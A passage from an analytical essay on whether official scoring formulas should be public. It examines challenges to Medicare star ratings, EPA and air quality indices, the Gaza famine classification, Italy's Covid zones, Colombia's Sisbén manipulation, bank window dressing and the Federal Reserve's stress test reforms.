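Wood refused to award Clover four stars and left the calculation to CMS, which arrived at 4.5, more than Clover had asked for. Dropping measures can easily have this effect. For example, a plan that averages 3.70 stars on 45 equally weighted measures is rounded to 3.5. If it averaged 3.0 on 20 measures that it successfully challenged, the remaining 25 average 4.26, which rounds to 4.5, so the plan gains a full star without any improvement in patient care.

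### The recalculation and the appeals

On 17 June 2026, three weeks after the ruling, CMS announced that it would recalculate bonus ratings for all the insurers, using only the approved data. It removed every measure of drug coverage and some others, including complaints about a plan, members choosing to leave and the availability of interpreters (Becker's, *CMS recalculates MA star ratings payments in wake of Clover lawsuit*). No plan's rating went down. *CMS recalculates Medicare Advantage stars after Clover lawsuit loss* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that analysts found average ratings barely changed.

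On 29 June, SCAN asked CMS to apply Wood's second finding to other insurers, and CMS refused the same day. SCAN says in its complaint that removing the second set of ten measures would raise its rating from 4 to 4.5 stars and bring in another $125 million. Elevance and Alignment also filed new suits in July, according to RISE's *Star ratings litigation*.

CMS appealed the Clover decision on 21 July to the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Georgia. The parties were still exchanging briefs in September, according to Georgetown Law's *Clover Insurance Company v. Department of Health and Human Services*. Humana's appeal is before the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, and the latest filing listed in Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. v. Department of Health and Human Services* is also from September. The appeals overlap because O'Connor held that the bonuses are not payments for services, so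 CMS did not need to consult, and Wood held the opposite.

CMS has done well in the appeals decided so far. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for it in June in *HMO Louisiana, Inc. v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) and in July in *Alignment Healthcare Inc. v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). The July case depended on how CMS ran a survey, so it settles neither of the questions in Clover's case.

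Clover had won a new score for itself, but other insurers still had to sue for theirs, and the dispute carried over to the next year's ratings. In October CVS Health sued in Georgia, complaining that CMS was still using methods a judge had rejected and putting its losses at more than $2 billion, according to Law360's *CVS Says Faulty Medicare Advantage Ratings Will Cost It $2B*. *CVS sues to prevent $2B Medicare Advantage star ratings hit* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that CVS was at least the fifth insurer to sue over the 2027 ratings, with arguments nearly identical to the others'.

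### Evidence against a hazard score

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a composite index to decide which polluted sites belong on the National Priorities List, its list for long-term clean-up. It scores each site from 0 to 100 on four routes by which pollution can reach people, such as groundwater and air. It squares the four scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. The cut-off is 28.5, so a site that scores 57 for groundwater and nothing for the other routes just qualifies:

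√(57² / 4) = 28.5

In *Genuine Parts Company v. EPA* (2018), a car-parts company and others challenged the listing of a site in Indianapolis. EPA had treated a shallow and a deeper aquifer as connected, which allowed it to count the people who drew water from the deeper one. The companies pointed to geological cross-sections, from the same studies EPA had relied on, that suggested a barrier between the two. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the listing because EPA had ignored the parts of the studies that did not support its view.

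Because the index was published, the companies could narrow a general complaint ("our site isn't that dangerous") to a specific question about whether water could pass between two layers. They did not have to show that the index was badly designed or that the site was safe, but they needed people who could read geological cross-sections and lawyers to argue the point in a federal appeals court.

### Challenging a secret score

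People can challenge a score even when its method is secret, as a group of Houston teachers and their union showed in 2017. The school district rated teachers with a private company's value-added model of pupils' test scores and could dismiss those who scored low. The company treated its formulas and source code as trade secrets, so teachers could not check their scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' main claim to go to trial. The US Constitution entitles public employees with a protected interest in their jobs to a fair procedure before they are dismissed. The judge reasoned that a score might be wrong because of anything from a typing mistake to a software bug, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out without access to the calculation. The district settled later that year and agreed not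 to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because he thought the district could rationally use even a flawed measure. As in the Medicare cases, the court was more willing to fault the procedure than the design.

Even if the Houston model had been published, correcting one teacher's data could have changed other teachers' scores, because the model estimated them all together. The district was unwilling to rerun the whole analysis to correct one mistake. CMS could recalculate the ratings of all Medicare Advantage plans within weeks because it could drop some measures and average the rest. A simple index makes a court's ruling more useful because the agency can easily carry it out.

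European Union law gives people direct rights against automated scores. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a woman whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and the outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Where the law permits such a decision, the person must normally be able to contest it and have a human review it.

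Without that ruling, an applicant could have been left with no explanation of the score, because the lender could not explain it and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to do so.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex mathematical formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that the company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a court or data protection authority,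 which would weigh the claim against her right to an explanation.

This fits the argument for readable rules rather well, and is a warning to agencies that think publishing a long formula is enough. Unlike a list of 959 weighted violations, the kitchen table could probably serve as an explanation almost by itself. But the court's suggestion mostly helps with recourse and correcting data. A customer who learns that a different address would have got her the contract can check whether the company has the right address, but can't tell whether addresses should count.

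EU data protection law gives these rights only to individuals, so a trucking company or an insurer cannot use them to demand an explanation of its own score.

### Which arguments depend on a readable index

The successful challenges can be sorted by whether the same argument would defeat a complex model:

| Challenger | Argument that succeeded | Would it work against a complex model? |
|---|---|---|
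| UnitedHealthcare | CMS broke its guidelines for test calls | Yes, if the guidelines were public |
| SCAN and Elevance | CMS did not apply its cap as the regulation required | Only if a regulation fixed that step |
| Clover | CMS used excluded data and did not consult | Yes |
| Genuine Parts | EPA ignored evidence against a finding that the score depended on | Only if the score depended on a finding that outsiders could identify |
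| Houston teachers | They could not check the scores | Yes, if it was secret |

Only two of the five arguments depended much on how the index worked. Clover's arguments could be used against a simple index that a department adopted without the required consultation, but they would fail against an unreadable model adopted after proper consultation and using only data the law allows. UnitedHealthcare needed the rules for collecting the data, which an agency can publish whatever model it uses.

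Judge Wood calls the process for assigning Medicare's star ratings complicated, and the technical notes run to hundreds of pages. Insurers challenge the ratings successfully because they employ people who can follow the notes and because they stand to gain hundreds of millions of dollars if they are right. Publishing the notes made a challenge possible for anyone with such staff. A patient who used the same rating to choose a plan would have struggled to find an error in it, and had no bonus at stake that could pay for a lawyer.

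Insurers sue when their ratings are too low, but nobody has much reason to sue when a rating is too high, although a patient might want that corrected too. When CMS recalculated the ratings in 2026, it let them rise but not fall. That was fair to plans that had already budgeted for their bonuses, but a procedure in which only the rated firms complain will tend to push ratings up, even if each complaint is justified.

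A carrier with ten trucks can use DataQs to dispute a false violation. If it objects to the weights instead, it can hardly afford to sue unless someone else shares the cost. The Houston teachers had a union, and a trade association joined Humana's suit. For firms without such backing, the 21-day review of a disputed record is likely to be more useful than the right to read the formula.

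## Public alerts and who can challenge them

A compliance rating applies to one firm, which can usually request a review, whereas an alert covers everyone in an area and usually gives nobody a clear right of appeal. An alert may last a day or a few weeks, so even a review as quick as the 21-day one that truckers get would often come too late. A café with empty outdoor tables on a smoky day loses money but has no record of its own to correct.

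Alerts are also hard to check afterwards. FMCSA could compare its index with later crashes, but a useful alert leads people to prevent some of what it predicted. The economist Hope Michelson says of hunger alerts that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong" (UC Santa Barbara, *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*).

### The US air quality index

The US Environmental Protection Agency calculates a separate index for each of several common pollutants, which EPA (2024) lists as particles, ozone, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide. For fine particles, those less than 2.5 micrometres wide, it uses the average concentration over 24 hours, in micrograms per cubic metre:

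| Category | Colour | Fine particles | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Green | 0 to 9.0 | 0 to 50 |
| Moderate | Yellow | 9.1 to 35.4 | 51 to 100 |
| Unhealthy for sensitive groups | Orange | 35.5 to 55.4 | 101 to 150 |
| Unhealthy | Red | 55.5 to 125.4 | 151 to 200 |
| Very unhealthy | Purple | 125.5 to 225.4 | 201 to 300 |
| Hazardous | Maroon | 225.5 and above | 301 and above |

Within each row the index rises in a straight line:

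I = (I_high − I_low) / (C_high − C_low) × (C − C_low) + I_low

C is the measured concentration, and the other values are the ends of the row it falls in. A concentration of 30 falls in the yellow row, so the index is 49/26.3 × 20.9 + 51, or about 90. The scale is easy to misread because each row has its own slope. An index of 100 looks twice as bad as an index of 50, but it represents almost four times the particle concentration.

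EPA changed some of these thresholds on 6 May 2024. The ceiling for "good" air fell from 12 to 9 micrograms, according to the air-monitoring company IQAir. A day with 10 micrograms used to score 42 and show green, but now scores 53 and shows yellow. EPA made the change to match its new limit on the annual average, which it lowered from 12 to 9 in the same rule while leaving the 24-hour limit alone. Applying a yearly limit to single days is a judgement about how cautious to be. Outsiders' main chance to dispute the new ceiling was the public comment period before EPA decided.

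The published index is the highest of the separate pollutant indices. Suppose ozone averages 0.068 parts per million over eight hours, for an ozone index of 93, and fine particles are at 30 micrograms. The day's index is 93. If the particles fell by 90 percent, to 3 micrograms, it would still be 93. As with the chemical plants, the maximum rule keeps good results from hiding a bad one. It also identifies the pollutant responsible, but it leaves out combined exposure. To include that, EPA would need to decide how much worse ozone is for people also breathing smoke, and the formula would become harder to apply by hand.

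Members of the public can check the arithmetic behind air quality alerts. In April 2026, one wrote to EPA about an apparent calculation error in a worked ozone example in its official guidance (Sher, 2026, *Correction in of Technical Assistance Document (EPA-454/B-24-002)*). The error was in the step that starts from a reading of 0.078 ppm. Ozone readings of 0.071 to 0.085 ppm correspond to Air Quality Index values of 101 to 150, so the result should be 125.5, which rounds to 126. EPA updated the guidance in May 2026, according to its air quality website, AirNow, but it revises the document from time to time, so the update may not have been a response to the letter. Such corrections help people who use the guidance later, but they can't change alerts that have already passed.

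### How analysts classify hunger

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, is a partnership of 21 organisations that rates areas from phase 1 (little or no hunger) to phase 5 (famine). Its ratings guide more than $6 billion of aid a year. An area reaches phase 3, "crisis", when at least 20 percent of its people are in urgent need.

Famine has three published thresholds. At least 20 percent of households must face an extreme lack of food. At least 30 percent of young children must be acutely malnourished, measured by weight for height. At least two people, or four children under five, per 10,000 must be dying each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

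Analysts apply these thresholds differently from the similar-looking ones in the chemical-plant index. They rarely have good data on all three, so they meet, compare whatever surveys exist and agree on a class. The IPC also has a category called "famine with reasonable evidence". FEWS NET (2025), a US-funded famine warning service, explains that this means there is direct evidence that an area has passed two thresholds, and analysts judge that it has probably passed the third.

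### The Gaza finding of August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, after its Famine Review Committee of outside experts had examined the analysis. No representative sample of children had been weighed and measured, so the committee used screenings of upper-arm circumference. The committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) gives the cut-off for this measure as 15 percent, not the 30 percent used for weight-for-height.

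Stein reported in *'Tailor-made for Hamas': Israel slams IPC report declaring famine in Gaza* that Israel's foreign ministry immediately accused the IPC of having "changed its own global standard". This charge is weak, because the arm measure was already in the IPC's technical manual and the committee had used the 15 percent line for Gaza since March 2024. But the IPC's public fact sheet had not mentioned that line, so its readers saw a different threshold from the one that decided the case. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the IPC added the figure to its diagram after news agencies asked about it.

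A more serious argument is over whether 15 percent by arm corresponds to 30 percent by weight. The committee relied on nine surveys from Jordan, Iraq and Yemen, where the median rate of malnutrition was 2.28 percent by weight and 1.23 percent by arm. The ratio is about 1.9, so 30 percent by weight would be roughly 15 or 16 percent by arm. *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli military body that handles civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, uses the same surveys to calculate a ratio for each country. It gets 1.33 for Yemen, 1.28 for Jordan and 0.68 for Iraq. Taking 1.3 as typical, it puts the famine cut-off near 23 percent by arm.

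In *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (December 2025), the IPC committee acknowledged that different ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different answers, and stood by 1.9. Neither figure is well founded. In a typical survey of the nine, about 2 percent of children were malnourished, so the surveys are weak evidence for the ratio where 15 or 30 percent are. Israel also cited an earlier paper by two nutrition researchers, Bilukha and Leidman, who advised against converting one measure into the other at all. If they are right, 23 percent has no better basis than 15 percent.

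The committee's best reply is that the 15 percent line doesn't determine the phase by itself. A result above it could mean phase 4 or phase 5, and the committee decides between them using evidence on food supplies, disease, clean water and other factors. It had reviewed Gaza four times before without finding famine. Using other evidence answers the complaint that the line is too easy to cross, but it also means that outsiders can't predict the phase from the line alone.

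The two sides also disagreed about which children to count:

- **The July total.** Israel's first objection was that an annex to the committee's report covered about 7,500 children, although results for over 15,700 were available and put malnutrition at 12.2 percent. According to Israel, the committee then explained that it had used a later, larger dataset that it hadn't published with the report.
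- **The split month.** The committee had asked for July in two halves because conditions were changing fast. A month can average 12.2 percent and still end above 15 if it starts near 9. Israel answered that neither half passed 15 percent in the published data, and accused the committee of moving the date of the largest sample in the later set.
- **Bias in the screenings.** Israel argued that clinics see more malnourished children than live in the general population. The committee acknowledged this possibility but thought the opposite bias was larger, since screenings often leave out children already in treatment and include many who have been receiving extra food.

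No one can settle the last point without a representative survey, and none has been done. The famine scholar Alex de Waal told the BBC that Israel doesn't permit the data collection. Israel says the IPC never applied to bring in staff for a survey. The committee says aid groups planned one during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could do it.

One July survey found very severe hunger in 36 percent of households in the governorate, while another found it in 12 percent. The food threshold is 20 percent, so the choice of survey could decide the result. Israel accused the committee of highlighting only the higher figure. The committee also pointed to other signs, such as 15 percent of households scavenging for food in rubbish.

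The evidence on deaths was the weakest. Israel calculated that a famine in Gaza City would kill 100 to 200 people a day. In mid-August, Gaza's health ministry was attributing about six deaths a day to malnutrition. The committee replied that the ministry's count misses people who die at home and people who die of injuries that fail to heal because they are starving. Both omissions are plausible, but the true number would have to be at least 16 times the reported one to reach Israel's lower figure. The committee inferred that Gaza had passed the threshold and said that it had no direct evidence.

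*Updated Gaza data shows famine claims likely inflated by UN-backed monitor*, a news article reposted by Human Rights Voices, reports that later malnutrition figures never passed the famine threshold, though it also cites experts who considered malnutrition devastating. In December the committee reaffirmed its finding after reviewing the data that had been available in August. It also argued that a forecast that prompts more aid has succeeded even if the famine doesn't spread. That argument is reasonable for its forecast for September, but the finding about July and early August described conditions at the time, so later records can count against it.

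The committee that approved the famine finding also answered the objections to it, and Israel had no independent body to appeal to. Israel instead took its case to the press and threatened the IPC's funding, as reported in Human Rights Voices' *Israel threatens to target UN hunger monitor's funding over 'fabricated' famine report*.

People in North Gaza had the opposite grievance. The committee judged conditions there to be similar or worse, but left the area unclassified because it had too little evidence. Publishing a threshold does not help people in places where nobody can count the deaths. *Rethinking current famine classification* criticises the system on similar grounds, arguing that the need for mortality data delays recognition until mass starvation is well advanced.

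### Estimates that stop just short of a crisis

In a 2025 article in *Nature Food*, Erin Lentz, Michelson and colleagues looked for bias in the IPC's routine assessments. The IPC had asked them for an evaluation in 2021. They examined nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries, made from 2017 to 2023, and focused on the 20 percent threshold between phases 2 and 3.

If analysts simply reported what they found, areas at 19 percent should be about as common as areas at 21 percent. Lentz and colleagues found more areas than expected just below the 20 percent threshold, and the pattern was stronger where the indicators contradicted each other. Using the same data, they estimated that 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million, so the official count could be missing about one in five people in urgent need.

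The people being scored would gain from a higher figure, so this isn't manipulation on their part. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks the committees fear being accused of exaggeration and undercount when in doubt. The bunching is good evidence that the cut-off influences the estimates. The figure of 66.2 million people missed by the count is less certain, because it depends on how the researchers combined conflicting indicators. The study concerns phase 3, so it can't show whether a different group of experts was too cautious or too bold about famine in Gaza.

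If an area is left at 19 percent, the figure is unlikely to be corrected. Residents may never learn that an analyst hesitated over it, and donors have no reason to challenge a figure that reduces what they are asked to pay.

### Italy's coloured regions

From November 2020 Italy sorted its regions into yellow, orange and red zones to control Covid-19. The colours had legal force. In a red zone, residents needed a reason such as work or health to leave home, most shops selling non-essential goods closed, and restaurants could sell only takeaways.

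The health ministry monitored 21 indicators, including hospital occupancy, testing and the completeness of each region's data. The reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, had especially heavy weight. In January 2021 the government set the threshold for red at 1.25, subject to the region's overall risk level. Regions supplied the case records, the national health institute calculated the figures, a joint committee reviewed them, and the health minister signed the order.

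Lombardy, a region of about ten million people, was classified as red on 17 January 2021, based on an estimated reproduction number of 1.4. Its president, Attilio Fontana, disputed the classification, and the region challenged it in an administrative court in Rome. Meanwhile, the region sent the institute updated records. The new estimate was 0.88, and Lombardy became orange on 24 January, after a week under the strictest rules.

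The institute estimated the number from people with symptoms, using the date they fell ill. Lombardy had submitted many cases with an onset date but no clinical state, and the calculation treated them as symptomatic. If 1,000 people fell ill in one period and 900 in the next, but the second count also included 500 people without symptoms, the epidemic would seem to grow by 40 percent while it was shrinking. When both counts include the same share of false cases, the ratio hardly changes, so a gap in the records could go unnoticed for months.

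The institute held the region responsible for the incomplete records and defended its method, which it used for every region. Lombardy insisted that its data had been correct and blamed the calculation. The correction didn't require them to agree on who was at fault, because both accepted that the institute should run the same formula on the new records.

### Who could supply a better number

Lombardy challenged the input data, the easiest kind of error to correct, and held the records that could change the result. Because the 1.25 threshold was published, the recalculated result was hard to dispute, though officials had chosen that threshold and decided how the other indicators should count. The region also had a government, lawyers and daily contact with the institute. A shopkeeper in Milan who suspected the same mistake would have had none of these. Shops there reopened only because the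 region's challenge succeeded.

In the Gaza dispute, the published thresholds let Israel identify the weak points precisely, including the ratio between two ways of measuring a child. The thresholds couldn't settle the dispute because the parties had no common dataset or outside judge, and the rules left the final weighing of evidence to the committee. For air quality, a citizen can recalculate the whole index from the monitor's readings, but the most contestable decisions are the breakpoints and the choice to ignore combined exposure. EPA makes those decisions in advance for the whole country, so on a particular smoky day a citizen can challenge only the reading.

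## Publishing the formula and gaming the score

A published threshold lets a firm show that an official has applied it wrongly, but it also lets the firm see how little it has to change to get past the threshold. The case for published rules rests on the assumption that few people will exploit this knowledge, and how many do depends partly on what an agency publishes.

### Four kinds of disclosure

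An agency can publish four things about an index, and each affects gaming differently, as the US truck regulator's index shows:

| Disclosure | What FMCSA publishes | Effect on gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The full method | Carriers can see which changes to their records would pay |
| Data | Every carrier's inspections, investigations and crashes | Outsiders can look for suspicious patterns |
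| Individual scores | Percentiles of passenger carriers only | Customers can react to a score, so more depends on it |
| Reasons for the design | Test results and replies to comments | Readers can see which indicators are weak stand-ins for the risk |

The gap in the third row exists because the FAST Act of 2015 made FMCSA hide freight carriers' percentiles. The method and the inspection records are still public, so a data company could probably rebuild much of a carrier's percentile by processing the records of its whole peer group. A large shipper could pay for that, but a shop that needs one pallet moved could not.

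Freight carriers can game the index as easily as before the law, since they still have the formula and their own results. The law did remove a motive for gaming it, because fewer customers now see the percentile. But customers who looked up percentiles also gave carriers a reason to drive more safely.

### When disclosure makes an index worse

The gaming argument applies when it costs a firm less to change an indicator than to reduce the risk the indicator represents. Once the firm knows how the indicator affects its score, it changes the indicator without reducing the risk, and the index becomes a worse guide to the risk than it was before publication.

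Suppose a restaurant's fridge is at 12°C and repairing it would cost the owner $800. Moving the thermometer to the coldest shelf is free, but the city fines owners it catches doing this $2,000. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, cheating costs $200 on average, and an owner who cares only about money will cheat. If they catch half, cheating costs $1,000 on average, so the repair is cheaper.

Publishing a formula can make an index less accurate even as kitchens improve. Imagine that 40 of a city's 100 kitchens have warm fridges. While the scoring is secret, the owners don't know that temperature counts, so they neither cheat nor repair anything, and the readings identify all 40. After the city publishes its table, 20 of these owners move the thermometer to get a cold reading, 8 repair the fridge and 12 do nothing. Now 88 kitchens have cold readings, and 20 of those readings, or 23 percent,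 are false, but the number of warm fridges has fallen from 40 to 32.

If the city has enough inspectors to visit every kitchen with a high reading and get the fridge repaired, secrecy is better. It leads to 40 repairs, while publication leads to 20 (8 by owners on their own and 12 after visits). If the city can make only 10 visits, secrecy leads to 10 repairs and publication to 18. FMCSA is more like the city in the second case, since it can review only a small fraction of carriers.

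The main reply to the gaming argument is that honest firms, like the 8 owners who repaired their fridges, also need to know what to improve. An association of tank truck companies welcomed FMCSA's broader violation groups because they would make it easier to choose training topics for staff. One individual liked the simpler weights because they made it "more attainable to get below thresholds". Knowing the formula helps a carrier do that, whether it fixes its brakes or looks for a loophole.

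Another reply is that some indicators are so hard to fake that publishing the formula hardly affects them. A chemical company can't fake the distance between its plant and the nearest homes, and a trucker can't easily change what a police officer wrote down at the roadside. Indicators that firms measure themselves are much easier to fake. In the restaurant example, the city could publish its whole table and still prevent most of the cheating by giving inspectors their own thermometers.

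### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia used a score called Sisbén to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, education and household members, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself.

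Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before then, there was no clear jump in the number of families at the cut-off score of 47. From 1998, many more families scored at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

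Camacho and Conover tested whether Colombians had become poorer or officials had become better at finding poor families. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no jump at 47. The municipalities were also interviewing roughly the same numbers of people in poor and better-off neighbourhoods as before.

When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the official ones and the jump was still there, so most of the cheating had affected the answers rather than the final score. They then looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 national survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people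 on a single day, all of whom scored 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions.

The test flagged only about 2 percent of the people in the sample, but it would miss officials who varied the false answers. It also depended on disclosure, because Camacho and Conover needed both the formula and the individual answers to recalculate the scores.

The timing is strong evidence that knowing the formula made cheating easier, but it does not prove that disclosure caused the whole jump. The government informed the municipalities at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without the formula. During the same years, families were learning that an interview was not enough and that they needed a low score, which may have increased demand for false scores.

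The jump was also 0.18 standard deviations larger where the previous mayoral election had been one standard deviation closer. It seemed smaller in places with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, though the evidence is weaker. The formula was the same everywhere, so these differences probably reflect how much a mayor's party could gain from extra votes and how likely somebody was to notice the cheating.

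Before officials had the formula, some politicians were already using the system by holding more interviews around elections, at a time when many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. In the published version of their study, Camacho and Conover (2011) call this behaviour strategic and the later jump corrupt. Secrecy made it harder to favour a particular family, but it did not keep politics out of the programme.

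Families can also cheat without help from officials. Camacho and Conover mention stories of Colombians who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. In the country of Georgia, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* that households themselves manipulated their welfare scores, and that many clustered at a score where benefits change.

### Banks at the end of the year

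Banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets this surcharge with an index of how important each bank is to the system. Almost everything about the index is public. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes each sampled bank's indicators and the global totals used to calculate the scores. It also publishes the cut-off score and the thresholds for each level of surcharge, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*.

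The score is open to gaming because its indicators describe a bank's balance sheet at the end of the year. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets and would need extra capital equal to 0.5% of them if its score crossed a threshold. It could avoid this $5 billion requirement by shrinking its balance sheet for a few days in December, a practice known as window dressing.

Because scores depend on global totals, a bank can't be sure in December what its score will be. If every bank in the sample cut its derivatives by 30 percent, the total would also fall by 30 percent, and no bank's share would change. Window dressing therefore raises the scores of banks that do less of it and shifts part of the surcharge onto them.

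The Basel Committee found that banks made sizeable adjustments around the year-end, particularly in derivatives. Its researchers attributed about half of the contractions they observed to window dressing by systemically important banks, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. This share is hard to estimate because a bank that shrinks in December may be trying to please its supervisor, its shareholders or both. Companies of all kinds tidy their balance sheets at reporting dates to impress investors, as Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* points out.

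In 2024 the committee proposed to keep the index public but replace the year-end figures with averages over the year, as Finadium's *Basel Committee consults on G-SIB window dressing* describes. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of some position all year but cuts it to $70 billion for the last ten days of December:

| Measurement | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Year-end | $70 billion |
| Average of four quarter-ends | $92.5 billion |
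| Average of twelve month-ends | $97.5 billion |
| Daily average | $99.2 billion |

Under daily averaging, the bank could report $70 billion only by holding about that much all year, which would make it smaller in fact. This makes the indicator harder to game while the formula stays public. The committee preferred daily averages, according to Retail Banker International.

Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that substantive evidence of window dressing was lacking and that daily or monthly averages would be a serious operational burden. They pointed out that banks can already report the indicators at each quarter-end. Their members would pay both the surcharge and the reporting costs, so their scepticism is unsurprising. Quarter-end reporting would help, but a bank could still shrink before each of the four reporting dates. Averaging may calm overnight lending between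 banks at the year-end, but it could also reduce how much banks are able to lend, according to *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The US Federal Reserve used to do the reverse of FMCSA. It published individual banks' results but kept much of the formula secret. Every year, its models estimate how large banks would fare in an imaginary severe recession. The results help to determine each bank's stress capital buffer, which the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines as

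buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends

If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12.5 percent to 9.4 percent in the imaginary recession, and the dividends it plans for four quarters equal 0.4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.1 plus 0.4, or 3.5 percent. The Federal Reserve told banks the scenario in advance and published some information about its models, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result.

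The main argument for keeping the models secret is that publishing them would let banks game the test. Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, predicts in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. Suppose the models assume a 4 percent loss on a type of loan, and a bank expects 7 percent. If the bank makes $10 billion of these loans, the test will show a loss of $400 million when the bank expects $700 million. Barr also expects banks to buy hedges that reduce their losses in the test but that they could not maintain in a real crisis.

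The danger is greater if many banks buy the assets that the models treat favourably, because a single flaw in the models would then affect the whole system. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and rely on the Federal Reserve's, a problem Barr calls "model monoculture". If publication turns out to be a mistake, the Federal Reserve can't undo it until it has changed the models substantially.

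Barr also doubts that public comments will improve the models evenly. Banks will object to the parts that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that underestimate risk, much as insurers sue only over Medicare ratings that are too low.

On the other side, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Federal Reserve also says in its proposal that banks could plan better if they knew how much capital each line of business would require, which might help them lend more.

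These arguments about contestability and recourse are fairly strong, since a bank with a surprising result could neither find an error in the model nor work out how to do better next time. But a bank that learns how to lower its requirement may reduce its actual risk or only the model's estimate of it, and the Federal Reserve cannot tell which from the test result. According to Barr, the proposal admitted that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much, so there is no figure to compare with the benefits.

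Barr calculated that the proposed loss models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to roughly $115 billion. This increase would result from changing the models and would occur even if they stayed secret. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset much of the increase, but Barr doubted this because the revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates.

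### From proposal to final rule

The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would open up the test, and banking groups sued it that month for more transparency. In October 2025 it published the models for comment. In February 2026 it decided to leave the buffers unchanged through 2027 so that the next ones could be based on models that reflected public comments, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Barr voted against this as well. In his view, the decision confirmed that public comment would make the tests stagnate, since banks would hold capital based on outdated results (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

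The Federal Reserve's board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr voting against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results, which it expects to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

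Averaging also reduces the benefit of some gaming. A hedge that a bank buys for one test and drops before the next will now have half its former effect on the buffer. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and only the one that causes the bigger loss will count, according to Bao's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), a Chinese news report. A hedge against one shock will do little for a bank unless it also works against the other. But neither measure helps much against a bank that permanently holds assets whose risk the models underestimate.

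Some critics want the test to matter less. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who now works for the campaign group Better Markets, thinks supervisors should use it to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, not to set capital requirements. According to Banking Dive, Barr had proposed a flexible test alongside individual capital requirements for each bank, and a bank lobby group objected that this would abandon the move towards transparency. If supervisors set those requirements by judgement, banks would have less opportunity to game a formula, but they would also find it harder to check how their requirements were set.

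### Who can game a secret formula

Secrecy stops gaming only if nobody who stands to gain can find out how the score works. In Colombia, the officials who ran the interviews learned the formula in 1997, and they were also best placed to abuse it. Families who lost out to those with false scores had less chance of finding out what had happened. Many false scores would have been harder to produce if the government had told officials nothing. But it had put the software in their offices, and an official could have learned a good deal about the formula by entering invented families and watching the scores.

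Large banks are in a similar position. They know their balance sheets and see their projected losses every year, and the largest must also run their own stress tests. If a bank adds $10 billion of commercial property loans and its projected losses rise by $800 million, it can guess that the model assumes a loss of about 8 percent on those loans. The guess may be poor because other things change in the same year, but it improves with each test. The smaller banks in the programme generally take the test only every other year and need not run their own, so they have less data from which to infer the model's assumptions.

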